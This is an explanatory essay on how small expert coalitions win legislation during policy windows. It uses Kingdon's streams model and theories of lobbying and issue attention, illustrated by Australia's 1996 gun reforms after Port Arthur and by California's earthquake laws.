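# How small expert coalitions win legislation during brief political openings

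## What a policy window is and why small expert groups depend on one

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania, Australia. Twelve days later, after years of failing to agree, the country's federal, state and territory governments agreed on uniform gun laws in the National Firearms Agreement. Alpers and Ghazarian, in *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control*, count 14 mass shootings in the 15 years before the reform, and note that gun control had been on the agenda at 20 of the 29 police ministers' conferences held since 1980.

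Political scientists call such an opening a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a law can pass. Small groups of professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and scientists, depend on these windows more than most because they have knowledge and public standing but rarely the money or membership to push a bill through a reluctant parliament. The Coalition for Gun Control, a volunteer body behind many of the Australian proposals, was one such group.

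### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he studied why some subjects get the US federal government's attention and others do not, looking mainly at health and transport. Kingdon started from the "garbage can model", a 1972 account of organisations whose members have little time and unclear preferences, and drift in and out of decisions. People in such organisations often have a favourite solution before they find a problem for it. Kingdon thought national politics worked in much the same way.

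He divided the process into three streams, each moving at its own pace. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) is the fullest modern account of them.

The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to deal with. Officials learn of a condition through a worsening indicator (such as a rising crime rate), through complaints about an existing programme, or through a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention. Someone still has to persuade others to see the condition as a problem, and as a particular kind of problem. The COVID-19 pandemic was a public health, civil rights and economic policy problem at once, and more data would not have settled which should take priority.

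In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government propose, criticise and recombine ideas, often for years. Kingdon called this process "softening up". The proposals that survive it tend to be technically feasible and affordable, to fit the specialists' values, and to have some chance of winning a majority.

The politics stream consists of the government and parliament of the day, parties, interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it.

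All three streams appear in the Australian case. In the problem stream, the Port Arthur massacre turned the easy sale of military-style semi-automatic rifles from a long-standing condition into an emergency. In the policy stream, a working party of the police ministers already had a document setting out uniform laws, in line with 11 earlier official reviews and with research that the Coalition for Gun Control had published. In the politics stream, John Howard, who had become prime minister in a landslide the month before the massacre, wanted the laws, and 90 to 95 per cent of the public approved.

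A focusing event alone had not been enough in 1987, when the problem was plain but the politics stream was not ready. That year, gunmen killed 15 people in two attacks in Melbourne, and Prime Minister Bob Hawke called a special conference of state premiers on firearms. The Australian constitution leaves most gun law to the states, and the effort failed when Queensland and Tasmania refused to join a national agreement.

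Kingdon called the joining of the streams "coupling", which becomes likely only while a window is open. Herweg and colleagues hold that a window can open in the problem stream, after a crisis, or in the politics stream, after a change of government or a swing in the national mood, but never in the policy stream. On this view, experts cannot open a window by writing a better proposal. *Policy windows for the environment*, by Rose, Mukherjee and colleagues, includes the arrival of a practical solution among the events that can help to open one. The Australian record fits Herweg and colleagues' view better, since reviews had recommended much the same laws for a decade and governments had not passed them.

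Someone also has to do the coupling. Kingdon calls this person the policy entrepreneur, who invests time and reputation in attaching a prepared proposal to a problem when a window opens. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) reduces the job to framing the problem, having a solution ready, and using the moment when policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. A British example shows how much the framing can matter. When the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent advisory body, reported on lead in petrol, the evidence that lead damaged health was still in dispute. According to Rose and colleagues, the commission avoided that dispute and argued that lead-free petrol would not impose unacceptable costs on industry or consumers, so there was no need to run the risk. The government cited the report in the House of Commons within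 an hour of publication and acted on it within months.

Kingdon thought that entrepreneurs did not control events, and he compared them to surfers waiting for the big wave. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, take the comparison to mean that even a skilled and well-connected entrepreneur can do only what their surroundings allow.

Kingdon wrote about how issues reach the agenda, which happens well before a law passes. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate step, in which government formally selects one of several competing ideas. Herweg and colleagues therefore add a political entrepreneur, an elected leader who takes up the proposal and assembles the majority for it. Howard played this part in Australia, but the policy entrepreneur is harder to identify. Rebecca Peters, then a law student, led the campaign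 from outside government, but Alpers and Ghazarian report that Daryl Smeaton, an official who had served on the police ministers' working party, was regarded as the architect of the laws. The coalition's research was one of several sources for the text that governments signed, so the case is good evidence for the value of a ready proposal but weaker evidence for the influence of any one group.

### What an expert coalition is

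An expert coalition is a small group whose influence comes mainly from its professional knowledge and standing rather than from money or mass membership.

A mass movement gets its influence from the number of its voters, marchers and subscribers. In the Australian dispute, opponents of the new laws held the biggest rally. An industry lobby represents businesses that stand to gain or lose money directly. It may employ excellent experts, but politicians listen to it mainly because of its funds, the jobs it can point to and its regular seat in consultations.

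The political scientist Paul Sabatier used a similar term, "advocacy coalition", for a much larger group. It covers everyone who shares basic beliefs about a policy and coordinates to some degree over a decade or more, including legislators, civil servants, journalists, researchers and interest groups. In Sabatier's sense, the Australian coalition for gun control would include police unions, churches, the Country Women's Association, the War Widows' Guild, and sympathetic ministers and officials. The expert coalition was the small core that supplied these allies with facts and proposals.

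Peter Haas's term "epistemic community" is closer. Haas, who studied international cooperation, meant a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Members of an epistemic community may only advise officials who are unsure what to do, whereas an expert coalition campaigns. An expert coalition can also draw on several professions, so a surgeon and a barrister who judge evidence differently can belong to the same one as long as they agree on the proposal. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, likewise treat epistemic communities and advocacy coalitions as distinct kinds of actor within Kingdon's model.

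Real groups do not fit these definitions exactly. The Australian campaign that Peters led had a small core but the support of some 350 organisations. Those organisations already existed, so the campaign did not have to recruit a mass membership of its own.

### Why small groups organise easily and are usually outspent

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why widely shared interests so often go unrepresented. A safer country is a collective good because all residents have it if one does, whether or not they helped bring it about. Suppose a law would be worth a total of *V* to *n* people who benefit equally, and the campaign for it costs *C*. One person acting alone gains from paying for the campaign only if *V/n* is greater than *C*. As *n* grows, this soon stops being true, and each person does better to wait for somebody else to pay.

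Suppose a law would bring 10 million people benefits of $10 each and cost five companies $4 million each, for a total benefit of $100 million and a total cost of $20 million. A campaign on either side costs $1 million. No member of the public would spend that much to gain $10, but any one of the companies could pay for the whole opposing campaign, defeat the law, and still be $3 million better off than if it had passed. On Olson's reasoning, all the money would be on the companies' side, even though the public's gain would be five times the companies' loss.

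Being small helps an expert coalition with part of this difficulty. A dozen people who know one another can agree on a plan in an evening, and they notice when one of them stops working. But the law they want benefits the public, and the coalition's small size gives the public no more reason to fund it. Olson's argument, applied strictly, implies that the experts should not bother either. Some of them do anyway, which is a limit of the theory. Professional duty, reputation and career prospects presumably explain much of their effort.

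Olson also saw that some organisations get round the problem by offering benefits only to members. One of his examples was the American Medical Association, which gave members journals and help against malpractice claims. Its lobbying was in effect a by-product. An expert coalition can benefit from the standing of such organisations without having to build its own, and medical and law societies were among the supporters of the Australian campaign. Opponents can benefit in the same way, since people join a shooting club to shoot and the club can then lobby in their name.

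In ordinary times this imbalance decides most contests, because changing the law takes years of meetings and a group with permanent staff can attend all of them. Alpers and Ghazarian describe a gun lobby that filled official consultative committees with its own people and kept politicians consulting and delaying for decades.

Small expert groups depend on policy windows mainly because a window briefly makes their resources more useful and their opponents' less so. The event that opens the window brings press coverage that no volunteer group could afford. Politicians have their own reasons to act, and delay starts to lose them votes. They may still lack a workable text and someone credible to vouch for it, which an expert coalition can prepare in advance with little money.

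People who work in politics often give a simpler version of the same argument. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an online essay about Washington, describes policymakers who are easy to meet and often agree in principle, yet do nothing because they are waiting for a crisis to raise the issue naturally. The title refers to Friedman's remark that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Unlike Friedman's model, Kingdon's allows for change without a crisis, since an election can also open a window, and it gives a reason why many crises produce no law.

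Neither version implies that the best idea wins. The essay's examples include the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened US security powers in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before any investigation was complete. Anyone with a prepared proposal can use a window, including an industry or a security agency.

### Whether anyone can see a window before it closes

The main criticism of Kingdon's model is that windows are easy to identify only afterwards. If a law passes, the analyst concludes that a window was open, and if it fails, that the window was shut or one of the streams was not ready. Because the model can explain any outcome this way, it predicts very little and is of limited use to a campaigner who has to decide this week whether to draw on goodwill built up over a decade.

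Loose research has made the difficulty worse. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies from a list that a leading specialist had chosen to show the model's promise, and found that some did not show a full grasp of its concepts. They blame how little a researcher has to read, since one book, or a couple of its chapters, is enough to produce a publishable case study. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on his model, but only 334 that seriously applied the model.

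Some scholars respond by turning the metaphor into claims that could prove false. Herweg and colleagues propose, for instance, that a government is very likely to act once a problem seems to threaten its re-election. An observer can check for that threat in polls and in the behaviour of nervous legislators before any vote. DeLeo and colleagues describe an international network of scholars who now test shared hypotheses of this kind across countries.

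Another reply is that many windows run to a timetable. Kingdon himself pointed to laws that come up for renewal on a fixed date. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, drew four types out of Kingdon's book:

- routine political windows, which follow fixed procedures such as elections and budgets
- discretionary political windows, which individual politicians choose to open
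- spillover windows, in which a related issue enters through a window that is already open
- random windows, which follow accidents and crises.

Howlett then counted how often six issues, among them acid rain, capital punishment and drug use, came up in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992. He used spectral analysis, which separates regular cycles in a series of numbers from random noise. All six issues showed fairly strong cycles, rather than the noise expected if windows opened at random. Mentions of acid rain rose and fell in cycles of six and twelve months, and those of capital punishment in cycles of five and thirty months.

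This is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't cover everything a campaigner would want to know. Howlett measured discussion rather than legislation, and the parliamentary calendar may explain much of the pattern in cycles of a few months. A window opened by a massacre would count as random in his classification, and a timetable can't predict it.

Rose and colleagues offer a more practical answer. They advise scientists to anticipate the windows that can be foreseen (treaty conferences, scheduled reforms of farm subsidies), respond quickly to those that cannot, frame their research to suit the moment, and persevere while windows are closed. The advice is sensible, but they illustrate it with success stories, which cannot show how many groups followed the same steps and failed. A convincing test would need to record forecasts in advance and count the false alarms.

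Scholars also disagree about how much preparation matters. Kingdon thought proposals needed long softening up before anyone would adopt them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study long periods of stability broken by sudden change, argue that some do not. In Cairney and Jones's summary of their work, a radical idea can succeed quickly if it reaches an institution with little commitment to the existing policy. Preparation may be less essential than the Australian case suggests, but it is still the part of the work that a small group can do without knowing when a window will open.

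### The five stages

Kingdon's model covers the period up to a decision. A campaign for a law starts earlier and finishes later, and its work falls into five stages:

1. Prepare: form the coalition, collect the evidence and draft a proposal that officials could adopt, while no window is open.
2. Recognise: judge whether an event has made politicians willing to act, and for how long.
3. Act: put the proposal in front of the people who can pass it before attention moves on.
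4. Support: once the government has committed itself, stop lobbying it and help it explain the law to the public.
5. Defend: guard the law against backsliding, which is its gradual weakening through amendments, exemptions or poor enforcement after attention fades.

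## Preparing the coalition and its proposals in advance

Australian campaigners had been preparing for at least nine years before the Port Arthur massacre. Coalitions for Gun Control formed in Tasmania in 1987, in Victoria in about 1988 and in New South Wales in about 1990. In the late 1960s, the families and friends of two teenage girls shot dead in Victoria had already set up a Committee to Register All Guns. In 1981 Richard Harding, a professor at the University of Western Australia, published a book on firearms and violence and convened the country's first conference on the subject. Simon Chapman, a Sydney public health academic and one of the coalition's main members from 1992 to 1996, recounts this early history in *The campaign for gun control*, a chapter of his book on the reform, *Over Our Dead Bodies* (1998).

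Chapman thought campaigners should plan for shootings the way hospitals plan for train crashes and large fires, without knowing when one will happen. The gun lobby found this distasteful. Roy Smith of the Sporting Shooters Association of New South Wales accused "do-gooders" of exploiting other people's tragedies. Chapman replied that campaigners who keep quiet out of respect when the public most wants change give up their best chance of preventing more deaths. Guns killed about 560 Australians a year in the six years before he wrote, mainly in suicides and single homicides that got little press coverage, rather than in massacres.

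### What Rebecca Peters changed

Rebecca Peters had worked as a journalist and radio producer, and was in her first year of law school in 1991 when a gunman killed seven people in the Sydney suburb of Strathfield. She read the New South Wales gun statutes and found them so thin that she thought a page was missing. Her first project as a volunteer for the coalition was to assess its resources and priorities, according to the University of Sydney's *Port Arthur and the battle for tougher gun laws* (2021), an alumni magazine article that draws on an interview with her. Over the next five years she and her colleagues:

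- rewrote the coalition's material so that journalists could use it immediately
- contacted every organisation that might care about gun control, including police and bank unions, medical associations, churches, women's groups and charities
- compared the gun laws of every state, noted what worked, and drew up national standards
- cut their demands to a list short enough for the media to report and for politicians to accept
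- planned what they would do after the next mass shooting.

The proposals on the list were uniform gun laws in every state, a ban on semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, registration of all other guns, and a requirement that each owner prove a good reason for having a gun.

Peters was also writing a thesis on the New South Wales laws, so she could explain to reporters what had gone wrong in a particular case. In October 1992 a man shot and killed six people in and around Terrigal, north of Sydney. Police had earlier gone to his home after a domestic dispute and confiscated the five guns they found. The state had no gun register, so they had no way of knowing that he owned a sixth.

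Between shootings, the coalition tried to keep the subject in the news. In 1995 a television journalist without a shooter's licence answered newspaper advertisements in Tasmania, bought two military-style semi-automatics, and handed them to the police. Roland Browne, a lawyer and the Tasmanian coalition's spokesman, appeared on the programme, and the police later interviewed both men. In New South Wales, the Health Department invited Chapman to suggest questions for a survey of 2,251 people. Ninety per cent of them supported gun registration, as did 83 per cent of rural respondents and 69 per cent of those with a gun on their property. These figures were evidence against the claim that registration would divide rural and urban people.

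The coalition also used official procedures already under way. A coroner was investigating the 1995 shooting of two police officers at Crescent Head, and the coalition's submission asked him to recommend registration and proof of reason. Three days before Port Arthur, Chapman published a newspaper article meant to embarrass the state government if it shelved the findings. The coroner recommended both measures, but the national agreement had overtaken his report by the time it came out.

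None of this persuaded the New South Wales government, which kept opposing registration until May 1996. Chapman thinks the effort helped later, when members of the public began using arguments and comparisons that the coalition had repeated for years. He was well placed to recognise them, but he couldn't show where people had learned them.

### The proposals that already existed

Australian governments jointly set up the National Committee on Violence in October 1988, after the two Melbourne shootings of 1987 (Herlihy and Scandia, *Progress Reports on Implementation of the National Committee on Violence Recommendations*). The committee reported in February 1990 with 138 recommendations on all kinds of violence. On firearms, it recommended uniform legislation nationwide, registration of all guns, a cooling-off period of at least 28 days, safety training, secure storage, and a ban on private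 sales (National Committee on Violence 1990). The May 1996 agreement included all of these. Chapman writes that the federal Attorney General, Daryl Williams, and his officials drafted the 1996 reforms from the committee's recommendations.

The committee was more cautious about semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. *The Public, the Police and Australian Gun Policy* (Sarre, 1996) notes that the committee did not seek a complete ban and would have let people with a specific need keep them. The 1996 agreement banned these guns with narrow exemptions, mainly for farmers, which was closer to what the coalition had asked for. The coalition may have influenced that choice, but the Port Arthur gunman had used two semi-automatic rifles, so ministers could easily have made the same choice on their own.

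The police ministers' working party had its document on uniform laws, but the states still would not agree. Sarre reports that Queensland, New South Wales and Tasmania walked out of talks on national licensing in 1991, and that another attempt failed in Hobart in November 1995, five months before the massacre.

State parliaments had already voted on some of the ideas. Bob Brown, a Green independent in Tasmania, put forward a bill for licensing, registration, safe storage and a ban on military firearms. The state parliament defeated it in 1987 and another of his bills in 1990. In New South Wales, a Labor government passed a law much like the later national scheme, but the government elected in 1988 overturned it.

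The coalition's own contribution to this stock was a bill for New South Wales. Early in 1996 Alan Corbett, a state parliamentarian from the small party A Better Future for Our Children, announced that he would introduce a comprehensive gun control bill, having consulted the coalition extensively about its contents. The bill was unlikely to pass because neither the government nor the opposition was likely to support it. Chapman says the campaigners hoped it would revive press interest and serve as a "model Bill lying ready for action in the right political climate".

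*Getting it right when the time is right* (Luetjens, 't Hart and Mintrom, 2019) credits this kind of readiness with the speed and effectiveness of the Australian reform. The University of Sydney article adds that governments had no excuse for calling another inquiry, because they already had the findings of earlier inquiries and the coalition's papers. Yet the Strathfield shooting in 1991 led to no national law, even though governments had held the committee's report for more than a year.

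### The supporters and the people who did the work

In the preface to his book, dated May 1998, Chapman says that over 300 organisations had supported the coalition's lobbying. The University of Sydney article, written 25 years after the massacre, says 350 were ready to respond when it happened. The figures are compatible, but Chapman counts support over the whole campaign rather than on a single date. Neither source lists the organisations, and "more than 300" is the safer figure. Chapman also mentions that hundreds of health, legal and community organisations made submissions on registration to the Crescent Head coroner, which suggests that support on this scale existed before Port Arthur.

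An organisation could lend its name with a committee vote and perhaps a letter, but very few people did the daily work. Chapman names six spokespeople in four states, including himself. Peters and most of the others were volunteers, and Browne fitted the campaign around his legal practice. The university article names four people who helped Peters most after the massacre. One was a university dean who lent the campaign a room. The only one being paid was a lawyer on loan from a women's legal centre.

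Governments gave the coalition no money. Chapman recalls hearing that the state Labor government would not fund it because some of its members had links to the Liberal Party, and that the federal Liberal government thought the same people were Labor supporters. The coalition lost two possible sponsors by staying out of party politics, but it remained free to work with whichever party was in office when a political opening came.

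A campaign with many supporters but few workers needs someone to keep the contact list up to date and know what each organisation has agreed to say.

### Legislative subsidy

An expert coalition can offer a busy legislator work that is already done. In Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying (*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, 2006), lobbyists mostly give research, drafting and political information to legislators who already agree with them, so that those legislators can do more on the issue.

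They were responding to two older theories, that lobbyists trade campaign money for votes and that they supply information which changes legislators' minds. If either were right, lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators. But studies of the US Congress going back to the 1960s had found that lobbyists spend most of their time with their firmest supporters. The donations were also oddly small. Thomas Stratmann estimated that farm groups raised theirs by only about $180 to win a vote during debate on the 1985 farm bill. And congressional offices regularly sought out research groups that had no donations to offer and no large membership to mobilise.

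Hall and Deardorff start from the fact that legislators have little time. Voting takes almost no effort, but shaping a law means writing amendments, negotiating and winning over colleagues. Legislators care about many issues and have a small staff for all of them, so they may agree with a group completely and still do nothing for it. A lobbyist who works on one or two issues and knows them well can help. In economic terms, this help changes the legislator's budget but not their preferences.

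Suppose a bill needs 200 hours of staff work and a legislator's office can spare 10 hours a week. The office alone would take 20 weeks, and public attention may well be gone by then. If an outside group does 160 of those hours, the office can finish the remaining 40 in 4 weeks. The group's work could therefore decide whether the bill is ready in time, and it is most useful if the group does it before the political opening begins.

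The example assumes that the office keeps spending 10 hours a week on the bill, but it might not. Suppose it has 40 staff hours a week and wants to spend a quarter of its effort on the bill. If a group does 4 hours of that work each week, the office has the equivalent of 44 hours, and a quarter of 44 is 11. It can reach 11 with the 4 donated hours and only 7 of its own. The bill gains one hour a week, and the other three donated hours free staff time for the legislator's other interests.

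An office that prefers to spend three quarters of its effort on the bill would go from 30 hours to 33, so the same help would add three hours instead of one. The model therefore predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, and that they will favour allies who can get more done, such as committee chairs. Help given to an opponent is wasted, and a lobbyist can't be sure what an undecided legislator will do with it.

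Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the recipient has to contribute too. Only a member can introduce a bill or bargain with colleagues as an equal, so an outside group's work is of little use until the member's staff join in. In the 200-hour example, the group donates 160 hours and the office contributes 40, so each office hour comes with four donated ones. An hour the office spends on this bill therefore produces five hours of progress, compared with one on any other issue, which gives the office a reason to move more staff onto the bill. If the office doubled its time to 20 hours a week and the group doubled its time too, they would finish in 2 weeks.

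Hall and Deardorff still expect lobbyists to try to change minds when a legislator has only weak views, a public vote is coming, and the result is in doubt. They consider that combination uncommon, but it is probably more common during a policy window, when members who had never thought much about an issue suddenly have to vote on it. A coalition should therefore prepare arguments for undecided members as well as drafts for its allies.

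Corbett's bill partly fits the model. He was already sympathetic, and the coalition gave him knowledge that a member of a tiny party would have struggled to gather alone. But he had no majority and no control over the parliamentary timetable, so he was not a productive ally in Hall and Deardorff's sense. Williams was much better placed, and a month before the massacre he told a newspaper he intended to pursue uniform gun laws. However, Chapman reports having had only occasional contact with the offices of the politicians passing the new laws, and he gives officials much of the credit for drafting them. The evidence for a subsidy is therefore clearer in Corbett's case than in the national agreement.

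Hall and Deardorff were also writing about the US Congress, where members have sizeable staffs and some freedom to ignore their party. In Australia, ministers control most legislation and members usually vote with their party. The same logic applies there, but a coalition would take its drafts to ministers' offices and government departments, because their staff's time matters most.

Hall and Deardorff themselves raise an objection about fairness. Research and drafting cost money, and businesses can pay for far more of both than volunteers can. If every group subsidises its own allies, legislators will work hardest on the causes with the richest supporters, even if no legislator does anything dishonest. Groups can also keep helping after a law passes. Hall and Miler apply the same idea to interest groups' support for legislators who challenge the decisions of government agencies.

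### Choosing allies, demands, drafts and speakers

Each ally that joins makes it harder for a small group to agree quickly, because it may want something added or softened, or take weeks to approve a statement. But a range of allies can answer objections that the core group cannot. The Conversation's *The arguments that carried Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* recounts that when the gun lobby said doctors, police and social workers should simply identify dangerous people, all three professions replied that most people who committed gun violence had no criminal or psychiatric record. The Australian campaigners got both quick agreement and a range of allies by having a few people write the demands, which many organisations endorsed without having to negotiate every word.

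Deciding how much to ask for is harder. A modest demand frightens fewer politicians and may pass in an ordinary year, but it may also let a government claim that it has dealt with the problem. In September 1995 the New South Wales government announced a 12-month amnesty for unlicensed shooters, with a $15 smoke detector voucher for those who gave up their guns. The premier told parliament he had consulted the coalition extensively, but Chapman says its representatives heard of the plan an hour beforehand, called it pitiful and refused to endorse it. Their endorsement would have made it easier for the government to keep refusing a register.

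An ambitious demand that has looked naive for years can suddenly become possible. Chapman writes that the 1996 agreement went beyond anything activists had imagined winning in a single package. That is a reason to work out the full reform in advance, including the parts that seem hopeless, and to decide privately which parts the group could give up. It is weaker evidence for demanding the full reform in public from the start. The New South Wales campaign concentrated on registration because its members believed other controls would fail without it.

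Whether to prepare a draft law or a set of principles depends partly on who has to pass the law. Drafting a bill forces a group to settle details such as exemptions and penalties, and it saves a sympathetic office many hours. But a bill written for one parliament may not fit another, and opponents can attack individual clauses. A national gun law for Australia needed the agreement of nine governments, each with its own statutes, so ministers first agreed on principles and then each state and territory passed its own law. The coalition was prepared for either route because it had proposed national standards and helped Corbett write a bill.

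A single spokesperson gives journalists one person to call and keeps the message consistent, but the work stops when that person is ill or exhausted. Several speakers can share the work and bring local knowledge, which mattered in Australia because gun laws differed from state to state. The Australian campaign used several, although Peters became the best known. Australian campaigners were still using this approach in December 2025, when a press release from the Australian Gun Safety Alliance (2025) offered interviews with Roland Browne and others from a public health association, a gun control group and a university. Several speakers help only if they all ask for the same thing, so the coalition has to agree on its demand first.

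### Signs of poor preparation

The clearest sign that a group is unprepared is that its members have not agreed on what to ask for. Its leaders can check by asking a few members separately what they would want from the government if it called tomorrow. If the answers differ, members will spend the first days of a political opening arguing with each other, and reporters will notice.

A group without a draft may know what it wants in general but be unable to say which existing law needs changing, who would be exempt, or what the change would cost. Officials will then write the text themselves or use somebody else's. The group should at least have a page of demands for ministers and the press and a longer document for the people who will draft the legislation.

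It is also a bad sign if no legislator or senior official trusts the group enough to take its call. Trust takes longer to build than a document takes to write, and last-minute work cannot replace it. One sympathetic legislator is a start, but allies in more than one party are safer. Chapman thought the gun lobby in New South Wales got its power from playing the main parties off against each other. Some people who write about AI policy see a similar gap in their own field. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that the field has proposals but lacks the positioning.

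The Tasmanian coalition had very little influence over its state government, but it had a meeting scheduled with the state police minister for Wednesday, 1 May 1996. Its members were preparing for it at Browne's home in Hobart on the afternoon of Sunday, 28 April, when the first reports came in from Port Arthur.

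## Recognising an opening and estimating how long it will last

When the first reports from Port Arthur reached Browne's home, nobody there could know that this shooting would change national law when earlier ones had not. Chapman writes in *The campaign for gun control* that just before the massacre, New South Wales had no tangible prospect of substantial reform apart from the publicity Corbett's bill might attract and whatever the coroner might recommend. A group in that position has to judge within days whether politicians have become willing to act and how long they will stay willing.

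### Windows opened by events and by politics

An event such as a massacre or an earthquake creates an opening by making a problem urgent. Politicians then want a response to that problem, and a proposal with no visible connection to the event is unlikely to interest them. When the opening comes instead from an election, a new minister or an expiring law, the people in office are new or have to make a decision anyway, and they may be looking for causes to adopt.

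Political windows are usually easier to foresee, although a minister may resign without warning. Nobody can forecast a massacre, but the inquiries and trials that follow one often have a timetable. The coalition published its newspaper article in April 1996 because it expected the Crescent Head coroner to report soon, and its estimate was off by only about a month.

The two kinds of opening can overlap. The Port Arthur massacre came less than two months after a change of federal government, so campaigners had an event and new people in office at the same time.

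### Why windows close

The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons a window closes. People believe the problem is fixed, or decide that the effort to fix it is making no progress. The crisis passes, or a key person leaves office. Sometimes no single proposal emerges.

Governments can bring about the first of these easily. Amnesties like the one in September 1995 were the standard response to shootings in New South Wales. Paul Whelan, the state police minister, said on television in May 1996 that this one had brought in about 9,500 guns, which he conceded was a drop in the bucket. After the Strathfield shooting in 1991, Tasmania's parliament passed a law allowing the police minister to outlaw certain rapid-fire guns, but no ban followed until a week after Port Arthur. Rebecca Peters told the University of Sydney that after each mass shooting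 the coverage quickly went away and the public assumed somebody had done something.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can use them, because policymakers turn to another problem before they have time to develop options from scratch.

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, explained why the public loses interest in problems that nobody has solved. Anthony Downs was an American economist, and his main example was the recent surge of concern about the environment. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

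1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed by a bad condition, but most of the public has not noticed it.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, including sacrifices by large groups that benefit from things as they are.
4. Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
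5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created earlier usually survive.

Downs thought only some problems went through this cycle. They tended to harm a minority, to result from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and to be unexciting once the dramatic events were over. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of his article, cites Gallup's surveys of what Americans consider the most important problem. The economy is a constant concern in these surveys, while concern about most other issues rises and falls.

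Gun violence in Australia had all three features. It directly harmed few people, many farmers and sport shooters valued easy access to guns, and most gun deaths got little coverage. By Chapman's count, for every victim of a mass shooting in Australia and New Zealand, nine more people died in less newsworthy gun murders.

If Downs is right, a campaign should try to pass its law in the second stage, before the people who will bear the cost have worked out what it is. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs never made clear whether governments act before or after the third stage begins. If they act before it, the complaints about cost arrive when an agency already has staff, a budget and people it serves who will defend it.

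Downs relied on his own observation, so Peters and Hogwood tested the idea with data. They counted 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67 per cent of the changes came in the 1970s. In the five areas that were busier in the decades after their peak than in those before it, the average difference was 66 per cent, which supports Downs's claim that an issue does not return to its old obscurity. But part of that difference may reflect the growth of the federal government, and a campaigner can't use figures by decade to judge whether a window will last a week or a year.

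In late June, eight weeks after the Port Arthur massacre, a media monitoring firm found that gun control was still the most discussed subject on radio and television in New South Wales. Few campaigns can expect attention to last that long, since Chapman thought the volume of coverage would rival that of the 1991 Gulf War. Opponents organised during the same weeks. Alpers and Ghazarian report that the country's largest pro-gun rally, which police put at 60,000 people, took place three weeks after the governments' agreement. In early May a politician could have promised new laws at little risk, but by June they would have faced organised opposition, even though public interest had hardly fallen.

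### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

In *After Disaster*, the American political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters get far more political attention than others. He adds to the usual definition of a focusing event that the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. Because the news is sudden, opponents of reform have no more warning than its supporters.

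In a later lecture, Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, set out the model behind the book. It treats the attention that a disaster gets as the result of five things:

- how much the news media cover it
- how many people it kills and how much damage it does
- how wide an area or population it affects
- how many groups start speaking about the issue
- whether what they say favours or opposes existing policy.

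Birkland writes in his Scholars Strategy Network summary, *Thomas A. Birkland*, that news coverage and damage were associated with greater attention for most disasters, but that the internal politics of each field also made a substantial difference. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland attributes this to earthquakes involving more politics, because people argued about what policy should be.

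In testimony to the US Congress, witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mainly about disaster relief. When they were not discussing a particular event, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, a policy they could promote between disasters.

After the 1906 earthquake in California, local boosters played down the danger, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America that same year. Boosters played down the danger again after the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake, though by then some people there accepted that building codes needed rules about earthquakes. In 1933 an earthquake struck Long Beach, in the Los Angeles area, and wrecked school buildings. The visible damage made denial difficult, and California soon passed the Field Act, which required new schools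 to be built to a higher standard.

Structural engineering became a discipline in its own right only between 1933 and the 1960s. The organised profession therefore explains California's later laws better than it explains the Field Act. Birkland matches each law to the earthquake that he thinks prompted it, and the gaps vary widely:

| Earthquake | Law | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act, 1933 | under 1 |
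| San Fernando, 1971 | Alquist-Priolo Earthquake Fault Zoning Act, 1972 | 1 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Hospital Safety Act, 1973 | 2 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Seismic Safety Commission Act, 1975 | 4 |
| Coalinga, 1983 | Unreinforced Masonry Building Law, 1986 | 3 |
| Mexico City, 1985 | California Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act, 1986 | 1 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Seismic Hazards Mapping Act, 1990 | 1 |

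Professionals probably kept raising the San Fernando earthquake with officials after most people had stopped thinking about it, since public alarm is unlikely to have lasted four years. An earthquake in Mexico also contributed to a Californian law, so the harm can happen outside the place that legislates. But the table lists only laws that passed and the causes attributed to them, so it leaves out earthquakes that led to no law.

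Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state law. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of the building code. The state changed the code and set up a catastrophe fund. A federal programme on wind damage followed only in 2004, 27 years after Congress had created the earthquake programme it was modelled on.

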